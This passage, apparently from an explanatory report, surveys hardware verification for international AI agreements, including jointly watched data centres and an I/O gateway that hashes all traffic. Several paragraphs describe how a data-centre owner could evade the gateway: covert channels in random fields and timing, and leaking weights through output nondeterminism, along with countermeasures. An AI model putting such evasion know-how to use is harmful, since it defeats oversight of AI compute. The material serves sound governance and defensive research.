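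Aarne and Petrie prefer an international body with staff from the rival blocs. During production, a representative of each bloc could watch the factory, and the machines could be set up so that they can't make a different chip without the body's approval. This makes secret changes harder, but the states would still rely on their own experts to recognise a suspicious choice.

### Guarding the data centre instead of the chip

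The enclosure doesn't have to be as strong if other people are watching it. *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* describes keeping AI chips in something like a military base, which several parties could monitor. An attacker might still steal the chips, but the other parties would notice and could respond while he was working out how to use them, so the enclosure would only need to slow him down. Technicians could also open it for repairs while the other parties watched.

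*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with a special data centre that both sides have verified. This centre would check confidential records without showing them to the other side. According to the report, this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further by removing the need for any chip that both parties trust. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through a gateway. A processor in the gateway would compute hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the traffic and send only those to the rival. The rival could later pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to submit the original data to the special centre, where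 substituted data would not match the hashes.

The owner needs to know that the hash processor isn't sending anything but hashes. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a light signal without electronics, gives the owner a copy of everything that goes to the rival. The owner can recompute the hashes and compare them with that copy. Because each hash has only one correct value, this check would work even if the rival made the processor and kept its design secret.

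The owner might also hide messages in parts of the network traffic that must be random. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before both reveal and combine them. If one side chose 1011 and the other 0110, comparing them digit by digit and writing 1 wherever they differ gives 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule, so the owner can't encode messages in small delays.

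This makes verification depend much less on the chip and more on the building. Inspectors must make sure that no radio, hidden cable or other route bypasses the gateway. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals can agree to physical inspections even though they probably can't agree on a chip. But a state may be unwilling to let foreigners inspect a data centre that it also uses for military work.

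The gateway makes it harder for the owner to get the results of secret computations out, but it doesn't stop the owner from running them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner could still hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment that an AI model produces, because repeated runs of the same model can differ slightly. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 fragments a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the owner controls every output and the chips run at full capacity.

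Making the models' calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and the researchers cite recent progress towards it. By June 2026 they had tested parts of the gateway, but only in a software simulation. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The hardware firm Amodo Design judged that only 4 of the 17 engineering projects needed for the approach were active, according to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a gateway.
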